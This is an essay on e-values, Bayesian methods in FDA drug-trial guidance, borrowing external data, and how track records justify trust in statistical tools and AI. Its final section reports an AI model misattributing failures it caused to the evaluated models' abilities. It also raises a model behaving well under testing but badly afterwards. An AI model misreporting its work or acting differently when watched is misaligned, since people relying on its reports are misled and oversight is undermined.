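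*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that remain valid whenever and for whatever reason the analyst stops. They include confidence sequences, which are intervals that all contain θ at the same time with probability at least 95%. One way to get such intervals for a normal mean is to compute the Bayes factor above for every candidate value and keep the values for which it is below 20. If the observations have standard deviation 1, the interval after 100 observations is the average ± 0.33, compared with ± 0.20 for the usual interval. After 10,000 observations it is ± 0.039, compared with ± 0.020. Ramdas and colleagues explain that the best methods of this kind all depend on fair-game processes like the gambler's money.

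More recent work has extended the guarantees. *Supermartingales for One-Sided Tests* (2025) shows that sequential t-tests for a positive mean keep their error rate when the true mean is below zero, not only when it is exactly zero. *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) considers researchers who choose the error level α after seeing the data, as people do when they call a result "significant at 1%". A test can allow this if its false alarms, each counted as 1/α, average at most 1 per experiment when the null hypothesis is true. The paper proves that any such test not dominated by another rejects when an e-value is at least 1/α.

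### What the freedom to stop costs

E-values need more extreme data than p-values to reject a null hypothesis. Bon and Robert count this in favor of e-values, but it also makes real effects harder to detect. We can measure the cost with the gambler's coin. A standard test tosses the coin 23 times and rejects fairness after 16 or more heads. Suppose the gambler instead stops when she has $20, or gives up after 35 tosses:

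| | 23 tosses, fixed in advance | Stop at $20 or after 35 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms if the coin is fair | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Chance of detecting a coin with 75% heads | 80% | 83% |
| Average tosses if heads is 75% | 23 | 21 |
| Average tosses if the coin is fair | 23 | 34 |

Early stopping thus makes up for much of the disadvantage when the coin is biased. But if she could make only 23 tosses, she would detect the bias 61% of the time instead of 80%. She also needs many more tosses when the coin is fair, which may be the usual case.

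How fast her money grows also depends on her guess of 75%. If heads really has a 60% chance, she will typically lose about 3% of her money per toss and may never detect the bias. If she instead bet according to a uniform prior on the chance of heads, her money would eventually grow for any biased coin, but she would have only $1.43 after 9 heads and 3 tails. An e-value therefore needs a good prior to have high power, but not to control its error rate.

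Bon and Robert also point out that a product of e-values needn't be a Bayes factor. Suppose two studies each give 9 heads and 3 tails, and the gambler starts each one with the uniform prior. The product of the two e-values is 2.05. A Bayesian would carry what she learned in the first study into the second, and her Bayes factor for the combined 18 heads and 6 tails would be 4.99. Both are valid e-values, but the product discards information.

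Anytime-valid tests don't solve the problem of estimating θ after stopping early. When heads has a 75% chance, the gambler will stop after eight straight heads 10% of the time, and the observed share of heads will then be 100%. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would estimate 90%, without correcting further for the stopping rule. If her prior matches the coins she meets, her estimates will be right on average across those coins, though not necessarily for this one.

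E-values, like type I error rates, don't account for base rates. A Bayesian who accepts the alternative hypothesis used to construct an e-value can multiply her prior odds by it, but this requires the prior that the frequentist wanted to avoid.

Ann and Ben both have an e-value of 4.81, far below the 20 needed to reject at the 5% level. Ben could have rejected with his p-value of 0.033, so he loses a significant result by switching to the e-value. If he recorded his plan before the trial and followed it, a frequentist has no reason to prefer the e-value. A reader who doesn't know why Ben stopped can't interpret the p-value, but can use the e-value as long as Ben chose the 75% in advance.

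## How drug regulators decide between the two

Drug regulators have to decide what kind of analysis to accept from a company that usually chooses its own trial's sample size, stopping plan and statistical analysis, and that profits if they approve the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has usually relied on a guaranteed error rate. Companies that plan a frequentist analysis almost always define success so that a drug with no effect has at most a 2.5% chance of achieving it. The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods also describes when a company can justify its trial in other ways.

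### Why an error rate suits a regulator

Suppose a company tests a blood pressure drug in a small trial, and the estimated reduction in blood pressure has a standard error of 5 points. By the usual rule, the trial succeeds if the estimated reduction is above 9.8 points (1.96 × 5), so a drug with no effect will pass 2.5% of the time.

Now suppose the company's scientists expect a reduction of about 10 points, so they use a normal prior with mean 10 and standard deviation 5. The posterior mean is halfway between 10 and the trial's estimate, and the posterior standard deviation is 3.5. The probability that the drug lowers blood pressure exceeds 97.5% whenever the estimate is above 3.9 points. A drug with no effect will pass this test 22% of the time.

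A company's scientists may sincerely believe in their drug, as people who have spent ten years on one tend to. The FDA can't easily check whether that belief is well founded, but it can check an error rate by simulating trials of a useless drug. The result doesn't depend on how optimistic or honest the company is.

The error rate also affects which drugs companies choose to test, as the economist Aleksey Tetenov has argued. Say approval is worth $1 billion and a trial costs $50 million. If a company knows its drug is useless, testing it at the 2.5% level brings in $25 million on average, so the company loses money. At 22%, it would bring in $220 million. A strict error rate can thus deter companies from testing drugs that only they know are useless. But 2.5% isn't strict enough if approval is worth $10 billion, because the same trial then brings in $250 million on average.

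These are strong arguments against letting a company's beliefs decide whether its drug gets approved. They are much weaker against a prior the regulator has examined and accepted, and they don't apply to a Bayesian calculation with a known error rate.

### A Bayesian calculation with a frequentist guarantee

Pfizer and BioNTech used such a calculation in their 2020 trial of a Covid-19 vaccine. They gave the vaccine to about half of the roughly 43,000 participants and a placebo to the rest, then waited for people to fall ill. The FDA wanted evidence that the vaccine's efficacy, the proportion by which it cuts the risk of illness, was above 30%.

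The unknown quantity was θ, the chance that any given case would be in the vaccine group. If efficacy is 30%, vaccinated people have 70% of the usual risk, so θ is 0.7/1.7, or about 41%. The companies gave θ a beta prior with parameters 0.700102 and 1, so that its mean corresponds to an efficacy of 30%. This prior has only about as much influence as 1.7 cases and gives a 54% probability that efficacy is above 30%.

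The trial would succeed if the posterior probability that efficacy was above 30% exceeded 98.6% at the final analysis, planned for 164 cases, or 99.5% at an earlier look. Because of the repeated looks, thresholds of 97.5% would have been too low. Statisticians can find suitable thresholds by simulating many trials of a vaccine with an efficacy of exactly 30%, in which each case has a 41% chance of being in the vaccine group, and counting how often any look leads to a declaration of success. The companies' thresholds kept this overall error rate below 2.5%.

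Meeting the final threshold of 98.6% required that at most 53 of the 164 cases be in the vaccine group, which means an observed efficacy of at least 52%. With no earlier looks at the data, a vaccine with 30% efficacy would have done this well a little over 1% of the time. The rest of the 2.5% allowed for the earlier looks.

Of the 170 cases, 8 were in the vaccine group. The estimated efficacy was 95%, with a 95% credible interval from 90.3% to 97.6%. A standard confidence interval would have run from about 90% to 98%, so the prior hardly mattered. The trial used Bayesian calculations, but the justification for its thresholds was frequentist. In earlier guidance on adaptive trials, which can change their design as data come in, the FDA called any trial designed around type I error and power inherently frequentist.

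### What the draft guidance asks for

In *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA expects most Bayesian trials to define success as Pr(d > a) > c. Here d is the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the posterior probability that the company must reach. The FDA describes three ways to choose a and c:

- The company can calibrate them to a type I error rate, as Pfizer and BioNTech did. To show that a drug is better than its comparator, it sets a to zero and finds the c that keeps the error rate at 2.5%. The FDA thinks this suits adaptive designs and priors that add no outside information.
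- The company and the FDA can interpret the posterior probability directly, if the prior accurately summarizes what people knew before the trial. A posterior probability of 0.98 then means a 2% chance that the drug doesn't work, and they have to judge whether 2% is small enough for the disease in question.
- They can weigh benefits and harms. For example, they might set a high enough to make up for the drug's risks, or choose the rule with the lowest expected loss from approving useless drugs and rejecting good ones.

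According to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026), most successful Bayesian submissions so far have been calibrated to a type I error rate. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) quotes Kert Viele of Berry Consultants, which designs Bayesian trials, calling the draft "a dramatic leap forward".

A company needs the FDA's agreement to skip the calibration and must then justify the design by its average performance. One measure is Bayesian power, the probability that the trial succeeds, averaged over a prior. Another is the probability of a correct decision, the share of successful simulated trials in which the drug really worked.

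For these simulations, the FDA distinguishes the analysis prior, which the company will use on the real data, from design priors, which generate the true effects. Companies should try a range of plausible design priors, including pessimistic ones.

The FDA wants the company to specify and justify its analysis prior in the protocol, before the trial. The requirements are heaviest when the prior borrows information from other studies:

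- The company has to explain why it needs to borrow and why the outside data are relevant. It should consider differences in patients, endpoints and standard care.
- It should review all the relevant evidence, including evidence that suggests the drug doesn't work, and explain why it excluded any source. It also has to describe how it avoided selecting favorable studies.
- It should report how many patients the prior is worth, and repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors.
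- Its simulations should cover cases in which the outside data mislead, including a drug with no effect in the new patients. It should also submit the simulation code and compare its design with simpler ones.

The second requirement is most relevant to the conflict of interest. According to the tutorial review *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*, borrowing outside data can make companies' trials smaller, faster and cheaper, with more statistical power. Companies therefore have good reason to judge such data relevant, but little reason to volunteer a skeptical prior, which treats large benefits as improbable. The FDA suggests considering a skeptical prior when several similar drugs have failed, but admits that this hasn't been standard practice.

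The FDA also gives examples of borrowing. The main trial of Rebyota, a treatment to prevent repeated *C. difficile* infections, used data from an earlier trial of the same product, and the FDA approved Rebyota in 2022. For the diabetes drugs empagliflozin and linagliptin, supporting analyses of trials in children borrowed data from adults. The reviewers decided that the disease was similar enough in children and adults to justify this, although it progresses differently.

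### Comments and the international guideline

The draft isn't binding. The FDA published it partly to meet a commitment to industry under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which has drug companies pay fees toward the cost of reviews. Comments were due by March 13, 2026, and congress.wiki (2026) lists 53. The Pediatric Inclusion Alliance (2026) welcomed the draft because many of the situations it covers arise in trials with children. The Duke-Margolis health policy institute asked for examples of future uses in its *RWE Collaborative Comment Letter on Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials* (2026) and noted that China's drug regulator had released its own Bayesian guidance. The FDA appears not to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

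Regulators are also working on a shared guideline for adaptive trials, E20, through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). ICH members endorsed a draft, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), for consultation in June 2025. According to the European Medicines Agency's page, *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, the draft discusses opportunities for Bayesian methods, and the agency asked for more examples. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that companies generally praised the draft but objected to having to justify adaptive designs more fully than ordinary ones. In *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, the Swiss regulator reported one final guideline from the June 2026 ICH assembly, an annex on good clinical practice rather than E20. The next assembly was due in November.

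### Borrowing from adults

Suppose the small blood pressure trial is in children, and its estimate again has a standard error of 5 points. An earlier adult trial found a reduction of 10 points, also with a standard error of 5. If the company uses the adult result as its prior, it has the same prior as the enthusiastic scientists. The type I error rate is again 22%, because it depends on the numbers in the prior and not on the evidence behind them.

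The adult result alone gives a 97.7% probability that the drug works, so the company would meet the 97.5% criterion without treating any children. The FDA warns about this problem and expects companies to discount adult data. One way to do this is with a power prior, which raises the likelihood of the adult data to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.25, each adult counts for a quarter as much, which doubles the adult standard error to 10 points.

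This table compares the rules, with power calculated for a true reduction of 10 points:

| Rule | Estimated reduction needed | Type I error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing, 97.5% threshold | 9.8 | 2.5% | 52% |
| Discounted adult data, 97.5% threshold | 8.5 | 4.5% | 62% |
| Full adult data, 97.5% threshold | 3.9 | 22% | 89% |
| Full adult data, 99.74% threshold | 9.8 | 2.5% | 52% |
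| No borrowing, one-sided test at the 22% level | 3.9 | 22% | 89% |

Borrowing raises power from 52% to 89%, but the whole gain disappears if the company then raises its threshold to bring the type I error rate back to 2.5%. The last row shows that the company could have had the same power without any adult data by using a less strict test.

### Why the gain disappears

Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, proved that this happens with any way of borrowing, under fairly common conditions. The argument runs as follows:

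1. The adult data are already in when the children's trial starts, so they are fixed numbers.
2. Whatever the borrowing method, the company can therefore list in advance which results in children will count as success.
3. In many standard problems there is a uniformly most powerful test. Among all lists with a given type I error rate, its list has the best chance of detecting a real effect, whatever the size of that effect. For a one-sided test, it consists of all results above some cutoff.
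4. A borrowing rule with a 2.5% error rate is one of these lists, so it can't have more power than the ordinary test at 2.5%.

Dynamic borrowing, where the analyst uses more of the adult data if the children's results resemble them, can still cause more false alarms. The aim is to increase power by borrowing a lot if the drug works in children as it does in adults, and to avoid false alarms by borrowing little if it doesn't. But the analyst has only the children's observed results to go by, and by chance a useless drug can produce results that resemble the adults'.

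Kopp-Schneider and her colleagues worked through a trial of 40 children in which a response rate of 20% would be uninteresting. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults had responded. Without borrowing from the adult data, the children's trial needed at least 13 responders, which gave a type I error rate of 4.3%. With fixed discounting or either of two dynamic methods, 12 responders were enough, and the error rate rose to 8.8%. A more generous dynamic method needed only 11, for an error rate that I calculate to be 16%. If the true response rate is 30%, power is 42% with a cutoff of 13, 56% with 12 and 69% with 11. When they raised the posterior thresholds to restore the original error rate, every method needed 13 responders.

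They also tried an extreme rule that borrows the adult data only if the response rates in children and adults match exactly. They assumed that 30 of 100 adults had responded. With a threshold high enough to control the error rate, the company would declare success if 12 children responded, or 16 or more, but not if 13, 14 or 15 did. Nobody would accept such a rule, and it has only 25% power at a true response rate of 30%.

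The theorem doesn't cover every case. If the adult data were also random and came from the same distribution as the children's, pooling them could increase power at the same error rate, but that would amount to running one larger trial. Some problems also have no uniformly most powerful test. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) considers trials that test one drug in several diseases at once. Borrowing can improve power there against chosen patterns of effects, but most borrowing methods aren't designed to control the error rate. The paper suggests that a standard method for multiple tests may be better if strict control is needed.

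Companies also borrow control patients from earlier trials so that fewer people receive a placebo. In *Bayesian borrowing in clinical trial test decisions*, presented at a European Medicines Agency workshop, Kopp-Schneider (2025) gave an example in which the ordinary test had a 2.5% error rate and 78% power. With dynamic borrowing, the error rate varied with the difference between the old and new control groups, reaching 4.7% in the worst case. Borrowing increases power without raising the error rate if the groups are similar enough, but nobody knows beforehand whether they will be. An ordinary test at the 4.7% level would have 86% power, and she concluded that borrowing controls typically does slightly worse than an ordinary test with the same worst-case error rate. *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo,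 2023) recommends this comparison because a borrowing method always looks better when compared with a stricter test.

### What the two sides make of it

A frequentist can conclude that borrowing adult data amounts to using a less strict test. If a 2.5% false positive rate is too strict for a rare childhood disease, the regulator could openly allow 10%. That would be easier to understand, and the company would have no reason to search for favorable adult data.

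Many Bayesians conclude instead that strict error control makes a company throw away relevant evidence. *Bayesian methods*, a paper about sepsis trials, defends relaxing that control in a trial called TIGRIS, which borrows data from an earlier trial of the same treatment. The TIGRIS planners accept a more than 5% chance of declaring a benefit if the treatment does nothing, because a stricter threshold would cancel the power gained by borrowing. Kopp-Schneider and her colleagues also favor giving up strict control when the outside data are relevant, and think the main question should be whether the prior information is trustworthy. They cite epilepsy trials in which the FDA accepted historical controls even though the type I error rate can rise to 100%.

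Some positions fall between the two. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), a calibrated Bayesian treats the error rate as a target for designing the trial and then uses the posterior as evidence. A subjective Bayesian thinks the posterior keeps its meaning without any calibration. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) proposes deciding in advance how much extra type I error to allow, depending on how far the new data conflict with the old.

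The FDA advises against using the type I error rate to measure how much a prior borrows. Part of its reasoning is that a company with an informative prior already assumes the drug has an effect, so it makes little sense to judge the prior by what happens when the drug has none. I don't find this convincing by itself, because the FDA worries that the company's assumption may be wrong, and the type I error rate measures what would happen then. The FDA also asks for simulations of a drug with no effect in the new patients, which address that worry better.

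What matters is how often effects in adults carry over to children. Suppose 1,000 drugs have the adult result in the example, and each either lowers children's blood pressure by 10 points or does nothing:

| Share that work in children | Rule | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Share of approvals that are useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | No borrowing | 464 | 3 | 0.5% |
| 90% | Discounted adult data | 559 | 5 | 0.8% |
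| 90% | Full adult data | 801 | 22 | 2.7% |
| 50% | No borrowing | 258 | 13 | 5% |
| 50% | Discounted adult data | 311 | 23 | 7% |
| 50% | Full adult data | 445 | 110 | 20% |

If 90% of the drugs work in children, insisting on a 2.5% error rate denies children 337 useful drugs in order to keep out 19 useless ones. If only half work, one in five approvals under full borrowing is a mistake. The type I error rates are the same in both halves of the table, so the FDA can't use them to determine which situation it is in. The company's estimate of the share of drugs that work in children is open to the same doubts as the enthusiastic scientists' prior, but regulators could make their own estimate from past drugs that companies tested in both adults and children.

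## Track records and attitudes to new tools

Regulators could settle part of the argument over adult data by counting how often adult results have held up in children. Many people decide whether to trust a statistical method similarly. They try it on problems where they can check the answer, and if it does well, they use it where they can't. This doesn't require deciding whether probabilities are beliefs or frequencies. Bayesian methods are a useful case to study because their supporters had the Dutch book argument and Wald's theorem for decades before most statisticians would put a prior on real data.

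### Breiman's challenge

In 1950 the mathematician William Feller warned in a classic probability textbook against advising a quality control engineer to use Bayes' rule, since the engineer cares about one machine, not an infinite population of them. Modern tests and estimates, he wrote, could be "not only defended but also applied". Gelman and Robert (2010) answer in *Not only defended but also applied* that Alan Turing and others had already used Bayesian methods to break codes in the Second World War. They think Feller's real mistake was to assume that because classical methods had handled standard problems, such as estimating a normal mean, they would also handle new ones.

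Supporters could be rash too. A reader of Gelman's blog recalls Ward Edwards, one of Savage's co-authors on the lion example, telling psychology students at the University of Michigan in 1966 or 1967 to ignore their statistics course because Bayesian statistics would soon change everything. The reader is glad the students didn't follow this advice.

The statistician Leo Breiman wanted to set philosophy aside and ask which approach works best on real data. The title of Breiman (1997), *No Bayesians in foxholes*, adapts the saying that there are no atheists in foxholes. He meant that nobody with a big, hard, real problem uses Bayesian methods. He searched an index of statistics articles from 1995 and 1996 for the word "data" and found almost 700 articles. Eight of them mentioned Bayes in the title or keywords, and only three of those seemed to apply a Bayesian analysis to a data set, with two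 or three parameters each. In 13 years as a full-time consultant on problems such as air pollution, radar and speech recognition, he had never come across a Bayesian application.

He also said he would change his mind if he saw "major success stories in complex, high-dimensional problems", where a Bayesian approach clearly beat all others on a problem many people had worked on.

Gelman replied on his blog nearly a decade later that such successes existed. His 1996 toxicology paper, published in a leading journal, used a model with 90 parameters and explained why it needed a prior to give reasonable results. Breiman's search had missed it, perhaps because few applied statisticians would think to list "data" as a keyword. Gelman's *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling* (2021) adds that successes already existed in psychometrics and political science, and that Breiman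 had made no serious attempt to find them.

Breiman's evidence was weaker than it sounded, because it showed that few people used Bayesian methods, not that the methods performed worse when people used them. Three applications are also too few to judge performance. If Bayesian methods performed best on half of all hard problems, there would still be a one in eight chance that they performed best on none of three.

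Gelman's reply also has a gap. Breiman had asked for a win over everyone else working on the same problem, whereas Gelman's 90-parameter model that needed a prior is a good example of a complex Bayesian application. Success stories also can't show how often a method succeeds. If a method beats its rivals on one hard problem in ten and a thousand people try it, they can report about a hundred successes. The examples do refute the claim that no Bayesians work on hard problems, and they are a good reason to try the methods.

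*Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling* also gives an explanation of why the methods work that doesn't assume anyone's prior is true. The statistician Hal Stern had taught Gelman that the data matter more than what the analyst does with them, so a good method lets the analyst use more data. For example, researchers had pooled several studies of the accuracy of coronavirus tests as if they were a single study. Gelman and a colleague instead used a hierarchical model, which let the accuracy differ between studies but still used the data from all of them. Breiman's methods also fit many parameters and control the resulting instability, so Gelman considers his approach and Breiman's closely related.

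Gelman thinks people's attitudes to methods come largely from direct experience. He thinks Breiman had seen the Bayesian theory of the 1970s and 1980s, but not the applied work in fields such as pharmacology. He uses the term "foxhole fallacy" for the belief that people who disagree with you abandon their views under pressure. The more a question about public opinion matters, the more he relies on Bayesian methods, and he accepts that other statisticians do the same with other methods. He thinks it is usually rational to use what has worked for you before when you are under pressure.

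A person's record with a statistical method reflects her own skill as well as the method, so two experts can reasonably trust different methods for the same problem. For the same reason, either expert's record is a poor guide for a beginner.

### What cheaper computation changed

Bayesian analysis was hard to apply to large models because the posterior has to add up to 1 over every possible combination of parameter values. With ten values for each of 90 parameters, there are 10⁹⁰ combinations. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids adding them up. In its simplest form, the computer does the following:

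1. Start at any combination of parameter values, and propose a small random change.
2. Divide the prior times the likelihood at the proposed values by the same product at the current values. The unknown total cancels.
3. If the ratio is at least 1, move to the proposed values. Otherwise, move with probability equal to the ratio.
4. Repeat many thousands of times, and treat the values along the way as draws from the posterior.

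Physicists published this method in 1953, and many statisticians adopted it around 1990, when they had the computers to run it. Gelman described how it changed his work in a comment on *Show, don't tell* (2025), a blog post by a developer of Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models. A well-known example in Gelman's textbook estimates the effect of coaching in eight schools. It has ten unknowns: the eight effects, their average and their spread. When he and his co-authors wrote the book, ten unknowns were so awkward to compute with that they integrated out nine of them by hand. He now rarely does such integrals and prefers to keep all the unknowns because that makes the model easier to extend.

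Allen Downey, who writes textbooks on Bayesian statistics, calls the lack of computing power a rationalization for decades of neglect of Bayesian methods, and blames open opposition more. Both explanations probably hold, but for different problems. The lack of computing power helps explain why there were so few 90-parameter models for Breiman to find, but it doesn't explain Feller's advice, because an engineer in 1950 could have updated a prior about one machine with pencil and paper.

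### How Bayesian methods became ordinary

When the consultant John Cook was in graduate school, someone confided to him that they were a "closet Bayesian" and feared for their career. Cook (2025) recalls in *the rise and fall of bayesian statistics* that the approach later became so fashionable that people used the word "Bayesian" much as they now use "AI". Someone said at the time that Bayes would have won once people stopped putting the word in their paper titles. Cook thinks this happened around 2013, the year he became a consultant. He had hoped to profit from the hype but found that it had faded, although the methods kept improving.

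Gelman agreed in August 2025 that only the hype had fallen. He puts "Peak Bayes" around 2010, after which Bayesian methods became part of the background. More people now use them, but the field has grown much faster, so their share of it has shrunk. He says many users now treat the full Bayesian answer as the ideal that their quicker calculations approximate, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea of a background standard.

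Gelman also describes a "Bayesian cringe", the feeling that one should apologize for using prior information. His own textbooks often use flat priors, which lead to results he wouldn't believe. With a flat prior, Bayesian intervals for simple problems are the same as confidence intervals, and Pfizer's prior hardly affected its vaccine result. Many people may therefore have accepted Bayesian computing without accepting strong priors, which is where the two schools disagree most.

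Acceptance also varies by task. In the comments on Gelman's post, Mayo conceded that researchers now widely use Bayes factors in place of significance tests, but she doesn't think they are an adequate replacement. In the same comments, Christian Hennig gave advice close to Steinhardt's rule: use a prior when it helps, after accounting for the difficulty of choosing and justifying one.

According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026), particle physicists have historically favored confidence intervals and hypothesis tests, while astrophysicists and cosmologists more commonly use Bayesian methods. A likely reason is that particle physicists can repeat a collision billions of times, so they find it natural to ask how a method would perform over repeated data sets. Cosmologists can simulate other universes but can observe only one. The nature of the parameters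 can't explain the difference, since the mass of a particle and the age of the universe are both single constants. Both fields have impressive results, so their records don't favor either approach.

### Carrying a record over to a new case

A track record is a count of how often a method has succeeded, so it is frequency evidence whether the method is Bayesian or frequentist. When Breiman asked for problems where Bayesian methods had won, he was asking for a frequentist evaluation, and Gelman accepted that standard. But a track record is weaker than one of Neyman's guarantees, because it covers only the parameter values and conditions that came up in past uses.

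To apply a record to a new case, we have to assume that the new case resembles the old ones. Laplace's calculation of the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow is the classic example. If an event has happened n times out of n, a flat prior on its probability gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen again. Gelman and Robert think the real problem is the model, which treats sunrises as independent events with a constant probability, rather than the flat prior that critics have ridiculed. The calculation uses the model's assumption for each of the n sunrises but uses the prior only once.

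If a tool was right on 50 tasks out of 50, Laplace's rule gives a 98% chance that it will be right on the next one. A frequentist can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is above 94%. Both figures are reliable only if the next task is like the first 50.

Suppose instead that a tool was right on 95 of 100 tasks, and its user now wants to try it on a different kind of task. She starts with a flat prior on its success rate there and decides how much each old task should count, as a company does when it discounts adult data with a power prior. She then checks five of the new tasks and finds three right answers:

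| Weight of each old task | Estimated success rate on new tasks | Estimate after 3 right out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 94% | 93% |
| One fifth | 91% | 85% |
| None | 50% | 57% |

The weight is a judgment about similarity, and it acts like a prior. The 100 old tasks give no information about which weight is right. The five new ones give a little, since a tool that was right 94% of the time would get three or fewer of them right only about 3% of the time. A frequentist can avoid the judgment by using only the new tasks, but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate then runs from 15% to 95%.

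People also can't build up a record for every kind of question. Haußmann and colleagues point out that researchers can check a prediction interval by seeing whether the next observation falls inside it, but they can't directly check an interval for a parameter because they never see the true value. Weather forecasters therefore have long records, while people who estimate physical constants have to evaluate a method by its record on simulations or predictions, which requires another judgment about how similar those cases are to the problem at hand.

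### Lessons for tools without guarantees

Bayesian methods came into ordinary use without a guarantee that holds at every parameter value. The credible interval from the single-reading example still has only 41% coverage when θ is 3, however well Bayesian methods work elsewhere. Cook's and Gelman's accounts support the conclusion, though neither draws it, that the lack of a guarantee isn't by itself a reason to refuse a tool, provided that people can check its results and the checks go well. A calibrated Bayesian already treats her own intervals this way.

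Skepticism about Bayesian methods is one case, and people remember it because the skeptics lost. Few people write histories of methods that statisticians were right to ignore, so this case doesn't show that skepticism about new tools is usually wrong.

Bayesian methods also had an advantage that some newer tools lack. A Bayesian has to write down her prior and her model, so a critic can object to them, change them and rerun the analysis. Downey counts this as a strength. Anyone who read Gelman's first voting model could see that it gave income the same effect in every state. When a Bayesian result looks wrong, *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020) recommends questioning the model and adding information to it. The user of a large neural network has no comparable list of assumptions to read, only millions or billions of numbers set during training.

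The contrast isn't absolute. *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling* notes that hierarchical Bayesian models, like neural networks, can be hard to understand, and that the programs that fit them are black boxes to their users. But a user who gets a strange answer from a hierarchical model can still read the model or ask someone who understands it.

Machine learning researchers had already relied on track records for years. In the 2023 online dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, one participant called neural networks an absolute victory for frequentists, arguing that researchers had tried many algorithms without quite understanding them and kept what worked, while Bayesian versions needed far more computation to do as well or worse. A commenter objected that trying things out is too generic to count as a frequentist success. That seems fair, since keeping what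 works isn't the same as proving an error rate. The participant's verdict on Bayesian machine learning applies to the methods of that time, and even then not everyone agreed. Gelman had written in 2021 that some of the best machine learning methods used Bayesian inference to average over uncertainty.

The other participant agreed that Bayesian machine learning had done badly, but doubted that testing was enough. An algorithm might behave well during tests and badly afterwards, like Yudkowsky's smile-producing AI, so people would need a theory that rules this out or a way to inspect the algorithm's internals. This concern is still relevant, and the Bayesian precedent doesn't address it, because a regression model gives the same answer to the same data whether or not anybody is testing it.

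### Checking AI tools

Bob's post describes a good check. Gelman had given him a model in which y depends on x, but the data contain only noisy readings of x. The true x for each data point is an extra unknown, which made the model slow to fit. Even after Bob improved the priors, about 100 steps of the computer's random walk gave as much information as one independent draw. He asked GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, to rewrite the program without the unknown x values.

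The main step is the same as in the single-reading example. With that example's numbers, x given the reading is normal with mean reading/2 and variance 1/2. If y is a + bx plus noise with variance σ², then y given the reading is normal with mean a + b × (reading/2) and variance σ² + b²/2, so the program no longer needs the true x. GPT-5 derived the general version, and the new program worked on the first try. Its results matched a much longer run of the original model, and it needed only about two steps per independent draw.

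Bob still intends to double-check all the math until he understands it, and then put it in Stan's user guide. The long run matched well, but it tested the program on only one data set. Checking the algebra can show that the program is right for every data set the model allows, which matters because readers will use it on their own data. He doesn't need to know how often GPT-5 makes mistakes, because he can check this answer directly.

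When people can't check each answer a tool gives, they have to rely on its track record, which for AI tools is often a benchmark score. Zhang, a statistician writing for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics in November 2025, wants researchers to treat benchmarks as experiments, with the rigor of clinical trials. He complains that leaderboards report single scores without a measure of uncertainty. If a model answers 65 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 55% to 74%. He sees statisticians as auditors and calibrators of AI tools, which often state unreliable probabilities.

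A confidence interval of this kind covers only questions like those in the benchmark. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the models met that standard, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of benchmark results. Another employer would have to judge how similar its own work is to Epoch's.

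Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) suggest in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmark scores don't carry over partly because benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for them. In their own round of tests, published a few weeks earlier, the leading models met on average 65% of the criteria by which Epoch would judge an employee, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. Those tests used earlier versions of both models. The Bayesian case also differs in that Bayes' theorem stayed the same while people gathered experience with it, whereas the user of an AI tool often has a record for a version that its developer has already replaced.

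In one task of that earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment to evaluate other models. It set the output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. By contrast, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. An employee can compare a chart with its data in a few minutes. To catch the pilot's mistake, she would have had to doubt a plausible result and check the settings behind it.
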